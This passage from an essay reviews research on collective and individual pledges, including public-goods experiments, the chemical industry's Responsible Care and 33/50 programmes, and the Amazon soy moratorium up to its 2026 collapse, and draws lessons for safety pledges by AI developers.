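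In a newer experiment, reported in *Acceptance or rejection of welfare migration*, each player proposed a contribution, and the median proposal became compulsory for the whole group. The median was nearly always above 80% of what players could give, and it held steady or rose over time. In ordinary public-goods games, contributions average no more than 50% and usually decline. Although players had to contribute, their own proposals set the level. Many people, including some who might not follow a demanding rule alone, will apparently vote for one if it also applies to everyone else.

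Making promises binding may not increase cooperation if each person binds only herself. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2011) let strangers make public statements before playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation was lower when players could publicly commit themselves to an action. One possible reason is that committing yourself to cooperate makes you easier to exploit, without assuring you that others will cooperate.

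What people promise also matters. In *The Path to Cooperative Action during Group Social Dilemmas*, Pavitt (2018) describes his own experiments in which groups drew on a shared, slowly regrowing resource. Groups that agreed on something specific, such as taking five points each per round, did better than groups that agreed to take "a small amount". He also reports that almost all of the groups found a strategy and stuck to it. A pledge to give outside testers two weeks with each model is closer to the specific kind of agreement than a pledge to "prioritise safety".

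Concern for reputation might partly substitute for a penalty. In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han (2023) built a mathematical model in which onlookers think badly of someone who defects, but only if both parties had promised to cooperate. Cooperation was stable in the model even though each onlooker judged privately. A joint promise helps because onlookers then know which conduct to condemn. If a company releases an untested AI model without having promised to test it, observers may not agree that it did anything wrong. However, this evidence comes only from a mathematical model, which gives onlookers a lot of information about who promised and who defected.

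Individuals often keep promises that nobody enforces, but the explicit promise may not be the reason. In two preregistered field experiments described in *Promises on the go*, most German university students kept their word even though doing so took effort or money. In the second experiment, they followed through about as often when they had simply agreed to the researchers' request as when they had explicitly promised.

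### Pledge and review

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each country sets its own emissions target, and other countries review its target and its progress. Nobody fines a country that falls short. This arrangement is called pledge and review, and AI developers could adopt it without giving anyone the power to punish them.

Barrett and Dannenberg's *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (2016) reports an experiment with 195 students in Germany, who played in groups of five. Each student had €19 in reserve, plus five black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Each chip contributed earned every member of the group 5 cents. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a "catastrophe" was certain and cost every member €20. Each chip beyond 50 cut the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points, to zero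 at 100.

Because a group had only 25 black chips, it couldn't reduce the risk without giving up expensive red ones. Once the group had contributed 50 chips, each additional €1 red chip returned 45 cents to its owner, 5 cents directly and 40 cents from the lower risk of losing €20. The five members together gained €2.25 from the chip, but its owner lost 55 cents by contributing it.

The players first proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged a number of chips and contributed in two stages. The target and pledges were not binding, but everyone saw everyone else's figures after each stage. In three versions of the game, the players also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The whole group saw each player's average grade, which had no effect on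 payments.

Review mostly affected players' targets and pledges, rather than their contributions. When players knew that grading would come right after the pledges or at the very end, they proposed targets about 13 chips higher than the average of 79 without review. Higher targets led to higher pledges. But when grading came after the pledges or between the two stages, contributions did not differ significantly from those in the game without review. When it came at the end, contributions were 19% higher, a borderline significant difference, and the average risk of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%. With about ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

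In every version of the experiment, average contributions were lower than average pledges, which were lower than the targets. Review can raise pledges more than it raises contributions, so an evaluator who counted only broken promises might conclude that review had done harm even if contributions rose slightly.

Barrett and Dannenberg also found that modest pledges were more informative than ambitious ones. With one exception, players who pledged little contributed little, but players who pledged a lot sometimes contributed a lot and sometimes very little. The other players seem to have noticed this, judging by the grades they gave. Before anybody had contributed, a higher pledge earned a better grade. Between the two stages, only contributions affected grades. At the end, a player who had pledged more got a worse grade than someone who had contributed the same but pledged less. Players graded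 themselves more leniently, giving their own conduct an average of 2.4 at the end, compared with 3.6 from the others (lower is better).

A few free riders could ruin a group. The researchers defined free riders as players who contributed five or fewer of their 20 chips in the first stage. The 11 most successful groups had only one free rider among them, while the six least successful had an average of 1.66 each. Players who had been willing to cooperate saw the free riders' low contributions and cut their own in the second stage. Visibility can therefore undermine a collective pledge as well as support it, because signers who see another signer break the pledge without consequence may stop keeping it themselves.

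Other laboratory versions of pledge and review have raised contributions more clearly, perhaps because they let cooperative players test each other's willingness before risking anything. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that pledge and review did harm, and recommended that countries combine it with other measures rather than abandon it.

### Which conditions rival companies could meet

A group pledge seems most likely to work when the group is small, everyone promises, everyone can see what the others do, and the promise is at least partly binding. A handful of competing companies would be a small enough group, and they might all promise. They would meet the last two conditions only if they let outsiders inspect them and accepted some penalty for breaking their word.

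Players have less incentive to free-ride in small groups. If the experimenter doubles the pot, a player in a group of five gets back 40% of what she contributes, but in a group of 15 she gets back only 13%. Small groups are also more likely to agree unanimously. If each company is 80% likely to sign, independently of the others, five companies would all sign 33% of the time, but 15 companies would do so only about 4% of the time. A conditional pledge, which doesn't bind a company until the others have signed too, could improve these odds because a company risks little by signing it.

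The relevant group is everyone who can compete, which may be larger than the group invited to sign. If five developers sign and a sixth could catch up within a year, the five are in much the same position as an experimental group with one player who refuses to promise. This problem doesn't arise in the experiments because nobody can join halfway through.

Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew exactly how many chips each of the others had contributed, and every chip was worth the same. But one developer can't easily see whether another tested a model properly, or whether ten days of one company's testing equal ten days of another's. Publishing a list of signatories is no substitute for this information. In the Namibian experiment, telling players who was in their group while keeping their contributions secret reduced cooperation. Companies would need an auditor who had access to their test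 records and reported early enough for the others to respond.

The evidence for binding promises is fairly strong, but most safety pledges carry no penalty, and adding one wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Two decades of research on public goods games had not settled whether letting players punish each other does more good than harm, so Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They found that it depended on the setting. For example, the extent to which longer games made punishment more effective depended on whether players could communicate. This is a reason to prefer penalties that companies agree on in advance, with a way to discuss an alleged breach, but nobody seems to have tested such a scheme on companies.

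Companies may also keep mutual promises less well than the people in these experiments, because companies decide in teams and almost all of the players decided alone. When psychologists had small teams play a one-off prisoner's dilemma for money, communication raised cooperation significantly between individuals but not between teams. The usual explanation is that teammates support each other in making the selfish choice. A chief executive who would feel bound by her word might still change her mind if her colleagues argue that the promise doesn't cover a particular launch.

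## Chemical companies: Responsible Care and the 33/50 programme

Around 1990, American chemical companies began making both collective and individual pledges. Their trade association adopted a joint code of conduct called Responsible Care. Some companies also individually promised the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to release less of 17 toxic chemicals under a programme called 33/50. Factories had recently started reporting their toxic emissions to the EPA every year, whether or not their owners had pledged anything, so researchers could compare signers with non-signers, which is rarely possible with safety pledges.

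### A joint code with no penalties

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company suffered for others' accidents and could do little about it alone. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had about 180 members, responded with Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership.

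Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products, and emergencies. The codes listed over 100 management practices but set no level of performance. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

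Responsible Care was a parallel collective pledge with only weak joint monitoring. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report and sent it to the association. No outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so, and a member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish each other for breaking a joint agreement, and this could also constrain the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

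As Jennifer Nash notes, companies could free-ride by staying out of the code and still benefiting from the association's lobbying. They could also free-ride by joining and doing very little. King and Lenox call the code a potential "smoke screen", because members that had adopted the same text looked alike to outsiders. After an accident, a negligent member could say that it had followed accepted industry practice. Some companies still had reason to make an effort. DuPont, for instance, was so large that it might gain from a better industry reputation even if smaller members contributed nothing.

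Responsible Care does seem to have protected companies' reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up the programme. This could mean that the public had good reason to trust the members more, or only that the programme hid their poor conduct.

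### Members' pollution

King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned roughly a third of the facilities. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. Members were larger and better known than non-members, and dirtier for their line of business. A simple comparison of the two groups' emissions would therefore be biased against the code.

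Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but this test was weak because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither analysis found that membership helped.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over those years, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large cut. But members cut their emissions no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began cutting theirs faster. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. If so, the code helped reduce non-members' emissions, but a comparison of members with non-members would count that benefit against it. They also concede that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, or may already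 have made the easiest cuts.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected to some of the data King and Lenox used. King and Lenox had estimated each plant's size partly from the ratio of one year's production to the previous year's, which plants reported inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with selection by using instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but don't directly affect the plant being studied. Suppose local officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Dow then has to do some of the work the code requires anyway, which makes it more likely to join, but the officials give it no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana do better than similar plants whose owners were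 under no such pressure, the code is a plausible cause.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of reductions. The estimate would be biased if, for example, Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its plants in Louisiana, but that would make Responsible Care look better than it was.

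The evidence that members did not cut pollution is stronger than the evidence on how much they increased it. The earlier working paper, which covered 2,735 plants, found no average effect in most analyses and an increase of 7–9% in several others. The published estimate was a 15.1% increase in pollution relative to a plant's size. It is unclear why members would pollute more, but companies that had joined for protection from critics may have felt less need to limit pollution.

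### Members' accidents

The same researchers got a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69.3%. They counted only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

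This estimate may be too high. Slides presenting Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* give uncorrected rates of 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year for members and 1.12 for non-members. The large estimate implies that members would have had 4.31 without the code, almost four times the actual rate among non-members. Members' plants probably were more dangerous, but this is a big gap to infer from a statistical model. The result was also significant only at the 10% level, and there were only 304 accidents in 14 years. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, they estimated that membership prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. That would still be a cut of nearly 30%, and they put the savings at $180 million a year.

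Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast with pollution to what each improvement costs a company and what the company gains. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance costs and less liability, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention to safety, which the code probably made them do. Chief executives had to sign the annual reports, plants audited themselves, and the heads of leading companies pressed laggards at quarterly regional meetings. Workers also had an interest in making the changes work.

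Cutting toxic emissions usually means redesigning a production process or buying treatment equipment. Several of the pollutants were unregulated, so a company might get little in return for the expense. Accident prevention resembled the earlier two-company game in which being careful is worthwhile if the other company is careful too, while pollution was closer to the prisoner's dilemma. By the same reasoning, an AI developer has more reason to keep a pledge to protect its models from theft than a pledge to study harms that fall mainly on other people. The explanation came after the results, though, and nobody has tested it by varying the costs while keeping the code the same.

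### What compulsory certification changed

The association added a voluntary peer review in 1996 and announced a larger reform in 2002. When The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's criticism, the industry replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had played a direct role in improving the programme. Public criticism may therefore have helped to change the pledge.

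The association had another reason to reform. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 but 75% in 2002. A company could no longer distinguish itself by doing what the law already required. Under the new rules, independent auditors had to certify each member's management system. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007.

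The audits don't seem to have changed members' performance much. The final version of that research, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), compared members' and non-members' plants before and after the change. It covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

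The accident result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that the code prevented accidents, because Li and her co-authors tested only whether certification added to the code's effect. Serious accidents are also rare enough that a study could miss a moderate improvement. The most likely explanation for the emissions result is that auditors checked only whether a company had a system for setting goals and reviewing progress. No rule limited how much it could emit, so a heavily polluting plant could pass if its system was well run.

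In *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024), the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits. It also reports that since 2017, members' emissions of nitrogen oxides have fallen by 19% and their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%, although 14% more facilities now report the latter. Without figures for non-members, we can learn little from either change about the code's effect.

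### Separate pledges to the EPA

The EPA started 33/50 in 1991. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* explains that the name comes from the programme's two targets, cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, from 1988 levels. Companies pledged individually. The EPA offered participants no relief from normal enforcement and said it would not single out companies that declined. It later reported that the programme had met its goals a year early.

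The targets were much more specific than anything in Responsible Care, but a programme that starts in 1991 and counts from 1988 gives credit for three years of cuts that it can't have caused. Here is an invented company that follows a steady trend:

| Year | Releases | Cut since 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 100 tonnes | |
| 1991 (joins 33/50) | 75 tonnes | 25% |
| 1995 | 50 tonnes | 50% |

The company met the target exactly, but half of the cut came before it joined. Its releases were already falling by about 9% a year, and at that rate they would have reached 51 tonnes in 1995 without any pledge, so the pledge's effect was about one tonne. Starting the count in 1991 removes the early cuts but not the trend. A difference-in-differences comparison would therefore still overstate the pledge's effect if the companies that joined were already cutting faster than the rest.

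Economists disagree about how much of the real decline the 33/50 programme caused. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and concluded that participation had reduced toxic releases, after correcting for the fact that companies chose whether to join. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied companies in 19 industry groups that the EPA had invited to join in 1991. They attributed the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 to a trend independent of the programme, which had, if anything, attracted some of the worst polluters.

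Later work has not settled the dispute. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants, but the difference was smaller when the data recorded participation by company instead of by plant.

Zhang and Khanna (2020), in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*, suggest that large and small polluters reacted in opposite ways, which the average hides. Large polluters that join attract scrutiny and risk accusations of greenwashing, so they have to make real cuts. Smaller ones can enjoy the good publicity with little risk of exposure. Among plants that joined in the first year, they estimated that participation cut emissions by 55% at those polluting above a certain level but more than doubled emissions at those below it. They didn't find this free-riding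 by smaller polluters when they included plants that joined later, so the estimated increase is fragile.

Some of the new practices also ended with the programme. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, which covers about 12,000 plants, found that participants did more than non-participants to avoid creating pollution, recycle waste and treat it. After the programme ended in 1995, participants kept their lead only in recycling and treatment, with more emphasis on treatment.

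The separate pledges under 33/50 did at least as well on pollution as the joint Responsible Care code, and possibly a good deal better. This is weak evidence against collective pledges, though, because the programmes differed in other ways. Companies in 33/50 had a list of chemicals, a percentage target and a deadline, and they answered to a regulator that published reports on their progress, while members of Responsible Care chose their own targets and answered to an association run by their peers. A company could also join both programmes, so a study of one may pick up some of the other's effect. Neither pledge was conditional, so comparing them can't show whether companies do more when their promises depend on their rivals' promises.

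### Pledges as a way to forestall law

Critics argue that companies join such programmes mainly to keep stricter laws away, and the evidence for that motive is fairly convincing. The chemical industry's association was founded in the nineteenth century to protect its members from harmful regulation, and Vidovic and her co-authors write that it launched Responsible Care partly because it expected stricter rules after Bhopal. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study by Michael Givel, who used the association's formerly confidential documents to argue that the code was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Khanna and Damon found that companies had a strong incentive to join 33/50 if joining might spare them the costs of mandatory rules.

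There is less evidence that the strategy worked. The share of the code's activities covered by law rose from 13% to 75%, which suggests that the code largely failed if the association hoped it would replace legislation. The code may still have delayed or weakened some laws, or it may have hastened them by showing lawmakers that companies could afford the practices. We can't observe which laws Congress would have passed without the code.

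A pledge can also be more effective when companies want to avoid regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe a theoretical model in which lawmakers will act if a voluntary programme fails. In this model, the companies with the most to lose from a new law cut their pollution to keep the programme credible, even though others free-ride. In practice, companies that never signed may also face regulatory pressure. Zhang and Khanna cite studies which found that participation in voluntary programmes made inspections less likely and shifted enforcement towards non-participants.

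King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of American nuclear plant operators that one detailed study credits with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation reduced competition among them. It also had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

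## Soy traders in the Amazon: one sector-wide moratorium and many company pledges

The chemical industry's joint code and its separate pledges to the EPA differed in too many ways to show whether joint pledges work better than individual ones. Soy traders in Brazil offer a closer comparison. In 2006 they jointly promised not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon rainforest. Between 2014 and 2019, several of the same traders separately promised to remove deforestation from all their soy, including soy from the Cerrado, the wooded savannah next to the Amazon. The joint pledge seems to have achieved far more, but it also had stricter rules and better monitoring.

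### A ban that nearly every buyer joined

In May 2006, Greenpeace published a report that linked three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the loss of millions of hectares of Amazon forest. Two months later, the trade associations for Brazil's soy processors and grain exporters announced the Amazon Soy Moratorium, a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land. The associations' members handled 90% of the trade in Amazon soy, according to *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020). The associations kept renewing the ban and extended it indefinitely in 2016.

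The ban originally applied to land cleared after July 2006. The signatories later moved the cut-off to July 2008 to match a revision of Brazil's forest law, so farmers could sell soy grown on land cleared between those dates. The moratorium was still much stricter than the law, which allows farmers in the Amazon to clear 20% of their land (Associated Press, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*, 2026).

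A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies monitored the ban. Each year it mapped where soy was growing and compared the map with the government's satellite records of deforestation. It then used a public land registry, and sometimes field visits, to identify who farmed each field that broke the ban, and put those farms on a list that every signatory had to check before buying. Rausch reports in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* that the monitoring covered 98% of the soy area in 2018–19, although it looked only at cleared patches larger than 25 hectares. By the group's own count, soy that violated the moratorium made up 1.4% of all soy grown in the Amazon.

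The number of signatories mattered because a farmer whom one trader turns away can usually sell to another. Researchers call it "leakage" when harm moves to other buyers or places instead of stopping. Suppose a farmer spends $1,000 to clear a hectare and would earn $1,500 from the soy he grows there. If one trader in ten refuses his soy, he can sell to another at about the same price and still make $500, so the first trader loses a supplier and the forest is still cleared. If nine in ten refuse, the tenth knows the farmer has no other buyer and may offer only $900, so he would lose $100 by clearing the hectare.

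### How much forest the moratorium saved

Direct clearing for soy almost stopped. Holly Gibbs, a researcher quoted in Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015), said that 30% of soy expansion had come from deforestation before the moratorium and only about 1% afterwards. But deforestation of all kinds fell by 84% in the Brazilian Amazon between 2004 and 2012. The government had created new reserves, raised penalties and put pressure on the districts with the worst records, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the moratorium's effect.

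Heilmayr and colleagues compared places rather than traders, since nearly every trader had signed and there were hardly any non-signers to study. They used satellite data on 279,360 forested points between 2002 and 2016 to compare the Amazon, where the moratorium applied, with the Cerrado, where it did not. Parts of both regions lie in the same states and come under the same federal policies against deforestation.

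| Land suitable for soy | Yearly deforestation before the moratorium | Yearly deforestation, 2006–2016 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3.2% | 1.1% | −2.1 |
| Neighbouring Cerrado | 2.7% | 1.3% | −1.4 |

Deforestation fell by about 0.7 percentage points more in the Amazon than in the Cerrado. This difference-in-differences estimate would overstate the moratorium's effect if the government had also enforced the law more strictly in the Amazon. Heilmayr and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on land unsuitable for soy, where stricter enforcement should also have reduced clearing but the moratorium should have had little effect. On that land, deforestation fell by only 0.13 points more in the Amazon, which could easily be chance. Subtracting this leaves about 0.57 points. In their full model, which estimates all these differences together, the moratorium's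 estimated effect is a reduction of 0.66 points, with a 95% range of 0.34 to 0.98.

The moratorium appears to have cut deforestation on soy-suitable land in the Amazon by about 35%, saving 18,000 square kilometres of forest over ten years. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9,000 to 27,000, but even 9,000 would be a large effect for a pledge without legal force. However, enforcement in the Amazon may have hit soy farmers harder than ranchers, which would look like an effect of the moratorium. Heilmayr and colleagues tested several policies that might have done this, including limits on credit for farmers who broke forest rules, and the moratorium still appeared to have a separate effect.

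The moratorium accounts for only about a quarter of the 2.6-point fall in deforestation on this land between 2002 and 2016. Much of the fall came before 2006. Crop prices also dropped in the late 2000s, and earlier research estimated that public policies cut Amazon deforestation by 54%.

The moratorium also worked only with the government's help. Heilmayr and colleagues split the land by whether the working group monitored it and whether the farmer had entered it in the public land registry.

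| Land under the moratorium | Change in yearly deforestation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Neither monitored nor registered | −0.16 (not statistically significant) |
| Monitored only | −1.14 |
| Registered only | −1.15 |
| Monitored and registered | −1.53 |

Where the moratorium didn't operate, registering land didn't significantly reduce clearing either. Some of the difference may come from location, because the working group monitored districts with a lot of soy, where there was more clearing to prevent. Still, it makes sense that farmers ignored a ban when nobody could link them to the land they had cleared.

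The moratorium might also have pushed soy farmers into the Cerrado. Extra clearing there would have harmed the Cerrado and biased the comparison by making the Amazon look better. Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign of this. For example, soy-suitable land in the Cerrado close to the Amazon did no worse than similar land farther away. They could not rule out displacement to more distant regions, so they make no claim about deforestation worldwide.

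The traders may not have given up much, since farmers could plant soy on old cattle pasture. The UCSB Bren School reports that soy production in the Amazon rose from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019. Farmers who wanted to clear forest bore most of the burden, which probably helped the pledge last as long as it did.

### Separate pledges by the same traders

zu Ermgassen, Ayre and colleagues (2020), in *Using supply chain data to monitor zero deforestation commitments*, traced Brazilian soy exports from 2006 to 2017 back to the municipalities that grew them. They assigned each trader a share of the recent deforestation for soy in those municipalities, in proportion to how much of the soy it exported. They then checked whether the figures improved after a trader made its own pledge.

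In the Amazon, deforestation linked to the traders declined after the moratorium, particularly once satellite monitoring began in 2008. But in the Cerrado, zu Ermgassen and colleagues found no improvement by Cargill after its 2014 pledge, or by Bunge and ADM after their 2015 pledges. Cargill had promised to halve deforestation in its supply chain by 2020 and end it by 2030. Amaggi, Louis Dreyfus and Glencore made their pledges too late for the data to show any effect.

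Differences between the companies that joined each kind of pledge can't easily explain this contrast, because Cargill, Bunge and ADM took part in both. However, the evidence on the separate pledges is thin, since it covers only their first two or three years. It also links traders to municipalities rather than farms, so a trader that bought from farms without deforestation in a heavily deforested municipality would get no credit.

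One difference was coverage. In 2017, companies with pledges handled 46.5% of the soy exported from the Cerrado, compared with about 90% in the Amazon. The Cerrado share had risen from zero in 2013 and was still growing. Mongabay's *To be effective, zero-deforestation pledges need a critical mass, study shows* (2022) reports that seven companies with around two-thirds of the Cerrado soy market had made pledges but had not carried them out along their whole supply chains.

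The separate pledges were also much vaguer. None of them barred traders from buying soy grown on land cleared after a fixed past date, so a Cerrado farmer who cleared his land in 2016 could still expect to sell his crop. The traders did not submit to independent audits, and what they published was not very reassuring. Bunge reported that it had flagged 98 farms for deforestation in 2017–18 and suspended nine of them. ADM reported explaining its policy to suppliers but did not say how many had broken it. Amaggi and Louis Dreyfus had lower deforestation figures than the market average, but those figures left out a trader they jointly owned that operated on the soy frontier. Including it would have raised Amaggi's 2017 figure fivefold and Louis Dreyfus's tenfold.

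Better rules might have made the separate pledges work. Gollnow, Cammelli and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Gaps in adoption and implementation* that the moratorium cut direct deforestation for soy by 57%. Their figure is higher than Heilmayr and colleagues' 35% partly because it excludes clearing for other purposes. If companies had carried out their Cerrado pledges as well as they carried out the moratorium, deforestation for soy there could have been 46% lower, even though many traders had made no pledge. This is a projection, but it suggests that poor implementation explains much of the difference between the two regions.

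The Cerrado is also a harder place to keep such a pledge. The law lets landowners clear 65–80% of a property there, and *Can companies end deforestation?* (Levy, 2022) found from interviews that producers felt entitled to do so. The traders did not solve the problem by acting together. In 2019, members of the Soft Commodities Forum pledged to eliminate deforestation from their supply chains, starting with the Cerrado. But they set no cut-off date, and at first they monitored only 25 municipalities, which supplied about a quarter of their Cerrado soy.

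### Meatpackers with too many competitors

In 2009, after another Greenpeace campaign, Brazil's four largest meatpackers signed the G4 Agreement, promising not to buy cattle from newly deforested land in the Amazon. This pledge was also collective, but many competing slaughterhouses did not join. In *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon could be halved*, Levy, Cammelli and colleagues (2023) compared the signers' market share in each district with changes in deforestation. They estimated that the agreement cut deforestation for cattle by 15% (±8 percentage points) between 2010 and 2018. If every company had adopted and carried out an effective pledge, the cut could have been 51% (±28 percentage points).

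The signers bought most of the cattle that ended up as exports, but much of Brazil's beef stays in the country. In Pará, the state with the most deforestation, they had only 26% of the market (Re Soil Foundation, 2023), so a rancher there could clear forest and sell to somebody else. In *The effectiveness of corporate zero-deforestation commitments at reducing agricultural deforestation in Brazil*, Levy (2023) reports that 74% of the deforestation his team identified took place in supply chains without any pledge. Another 21% was on ranches that supplied the pledging companies indirectly. A rancher who clears forest can sell his calves to a neighbour with a clean record, who fattens them and sells them to a signer. Levy's thesis also found that ranchers who deforested were more likely to switch to such intermediaries.

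Alix-Garcia and Gibbs (2017), in *Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage*, found that the cattle agreements had no average effect on forest cover around the signers' slaughterhouses by the end of 2014. The 15% estimate covers four more years and uses a finer measure of market share, but the effect is still modest.

Levy concluded in a thesis that the cattle pledges worked only where the pledging companies had a high market share. If the same is true of soy, a single company might protect some forest on its own in a district where it buys most of the crop. Such districts may not be so rare, since zu Ermgassen and colleagues estimated that 48–67% of soy came from municipalities where three or fewer companies were buying.

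### The competition-law objection

The moratorium worked because farmers who cleared forest had almost nobody left to sell to, but this also made it legally vulnerable. Competition law usually restricts agreements among rival buyers because the buyers can use them to force down prices or shut out suppliers. In the example above, the tenth trader could offer as little as $900 only because the other nine had agreed not to buy.

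Opponents in the soy industry called the moratorium a kind of cartel that imposed stricter limits than Brazil's Forest Code, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *STF valida moratória da soja e mantém restrições estaduais*. They also had a point about democracy, because elected lawmakers had decided how much forest a farmer may clear, and a group of companies, some of them foreign, had in practice overruled that decision.

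Supporters can reply that the moratorium restricted where soy came from, not what traders paid for it. The government helped monitor it and later endorsed it, and production more than tripled while it was in force. Supporters can also argue that when one trader refuses soy alone, it usually goes to a competitor, so a rule against joint refusals would permit only the pledges that don't work. I'd be wary of applying this argument to every agreement that companies say is in the public interest, but the moratorium had unusually good evidence of its benefits and a public cut-off date that anyone could check. Banks faced similar objections before their climate alliance ended, and AI developers could face them if they agreed to slow down together.

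### The withdrawal of 2026

According to the encyclopedia entry *Amazon Soy Moratorium*, Brazil's competition authority decided in September 2025 to suspend the moratorium from 1 January 2026. Several soy-producing states, including Mato Grosso, had passed laws that withdrew tax benefits from companies whose environmental rules for suppliers went beyond the law. The competition case threatened the traders' joint agreement, but the tax laws could also penalise a company that acted alone.

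In January 2026, the soy processors' association, ABIOVE, said it would withdraw from the moratorium. ADM, Cargill and the Chinese trader Cofco were among the companies that left, according to Ámbito's *Alerta ambiental*. Companies could have stayed individually if they gave up Mato Grosso's tax breaks. Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) reported that by July the moratorium's website no longer listed any signatories.

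The two causes are hard to separate, but Yahoo News' *Collapse of Amazon soy pact to unleash new deforestation* (2026) treats the tax laws as decisive. The laws made leaving more profitable for each trader, whatever the others did. Once most had left, a trader that stayed would have paid more tax than its rivals while protecting very little forest, because farmers could sell to those rivals instead. A pledge that depends on nearly everyone taking part can therefore collapse quickly, even after almost 20 years.

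The Supreme Court sent both disputes to mediation in March, according to Dialogue Earth, and ruled on 12 August 2026. It held that the moratorium was constitutional and ended the pending court and administrative cases against it. But it upheld the parts of the laws in Mato Grosso and Rondônia that deny tax incentives to companies that join such agreements. Justice Flávio Dino, whose opinion prevailed, reasoned that companies are free to choose what they buy but that the state doesn't have to follow their wishes. Edson Fachin disagreed about the tax laws, arguing that states may not use taxes to punish companies for protecting the environment more than the law requires. Three other justices thought the competition authority should judge the moratorium instead.

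Dino's argument about companies' freedom to choose applies better to one buyer than to an agreement among nearly all of them. The ruling spared the traders compensation claims that could have reached billions of reais. It also left them free to make another joint pledge, but they would lose their tax breaks if they did. ABIOVE's president, André Nassar, thought his members were unlikely to return to such an agreement.

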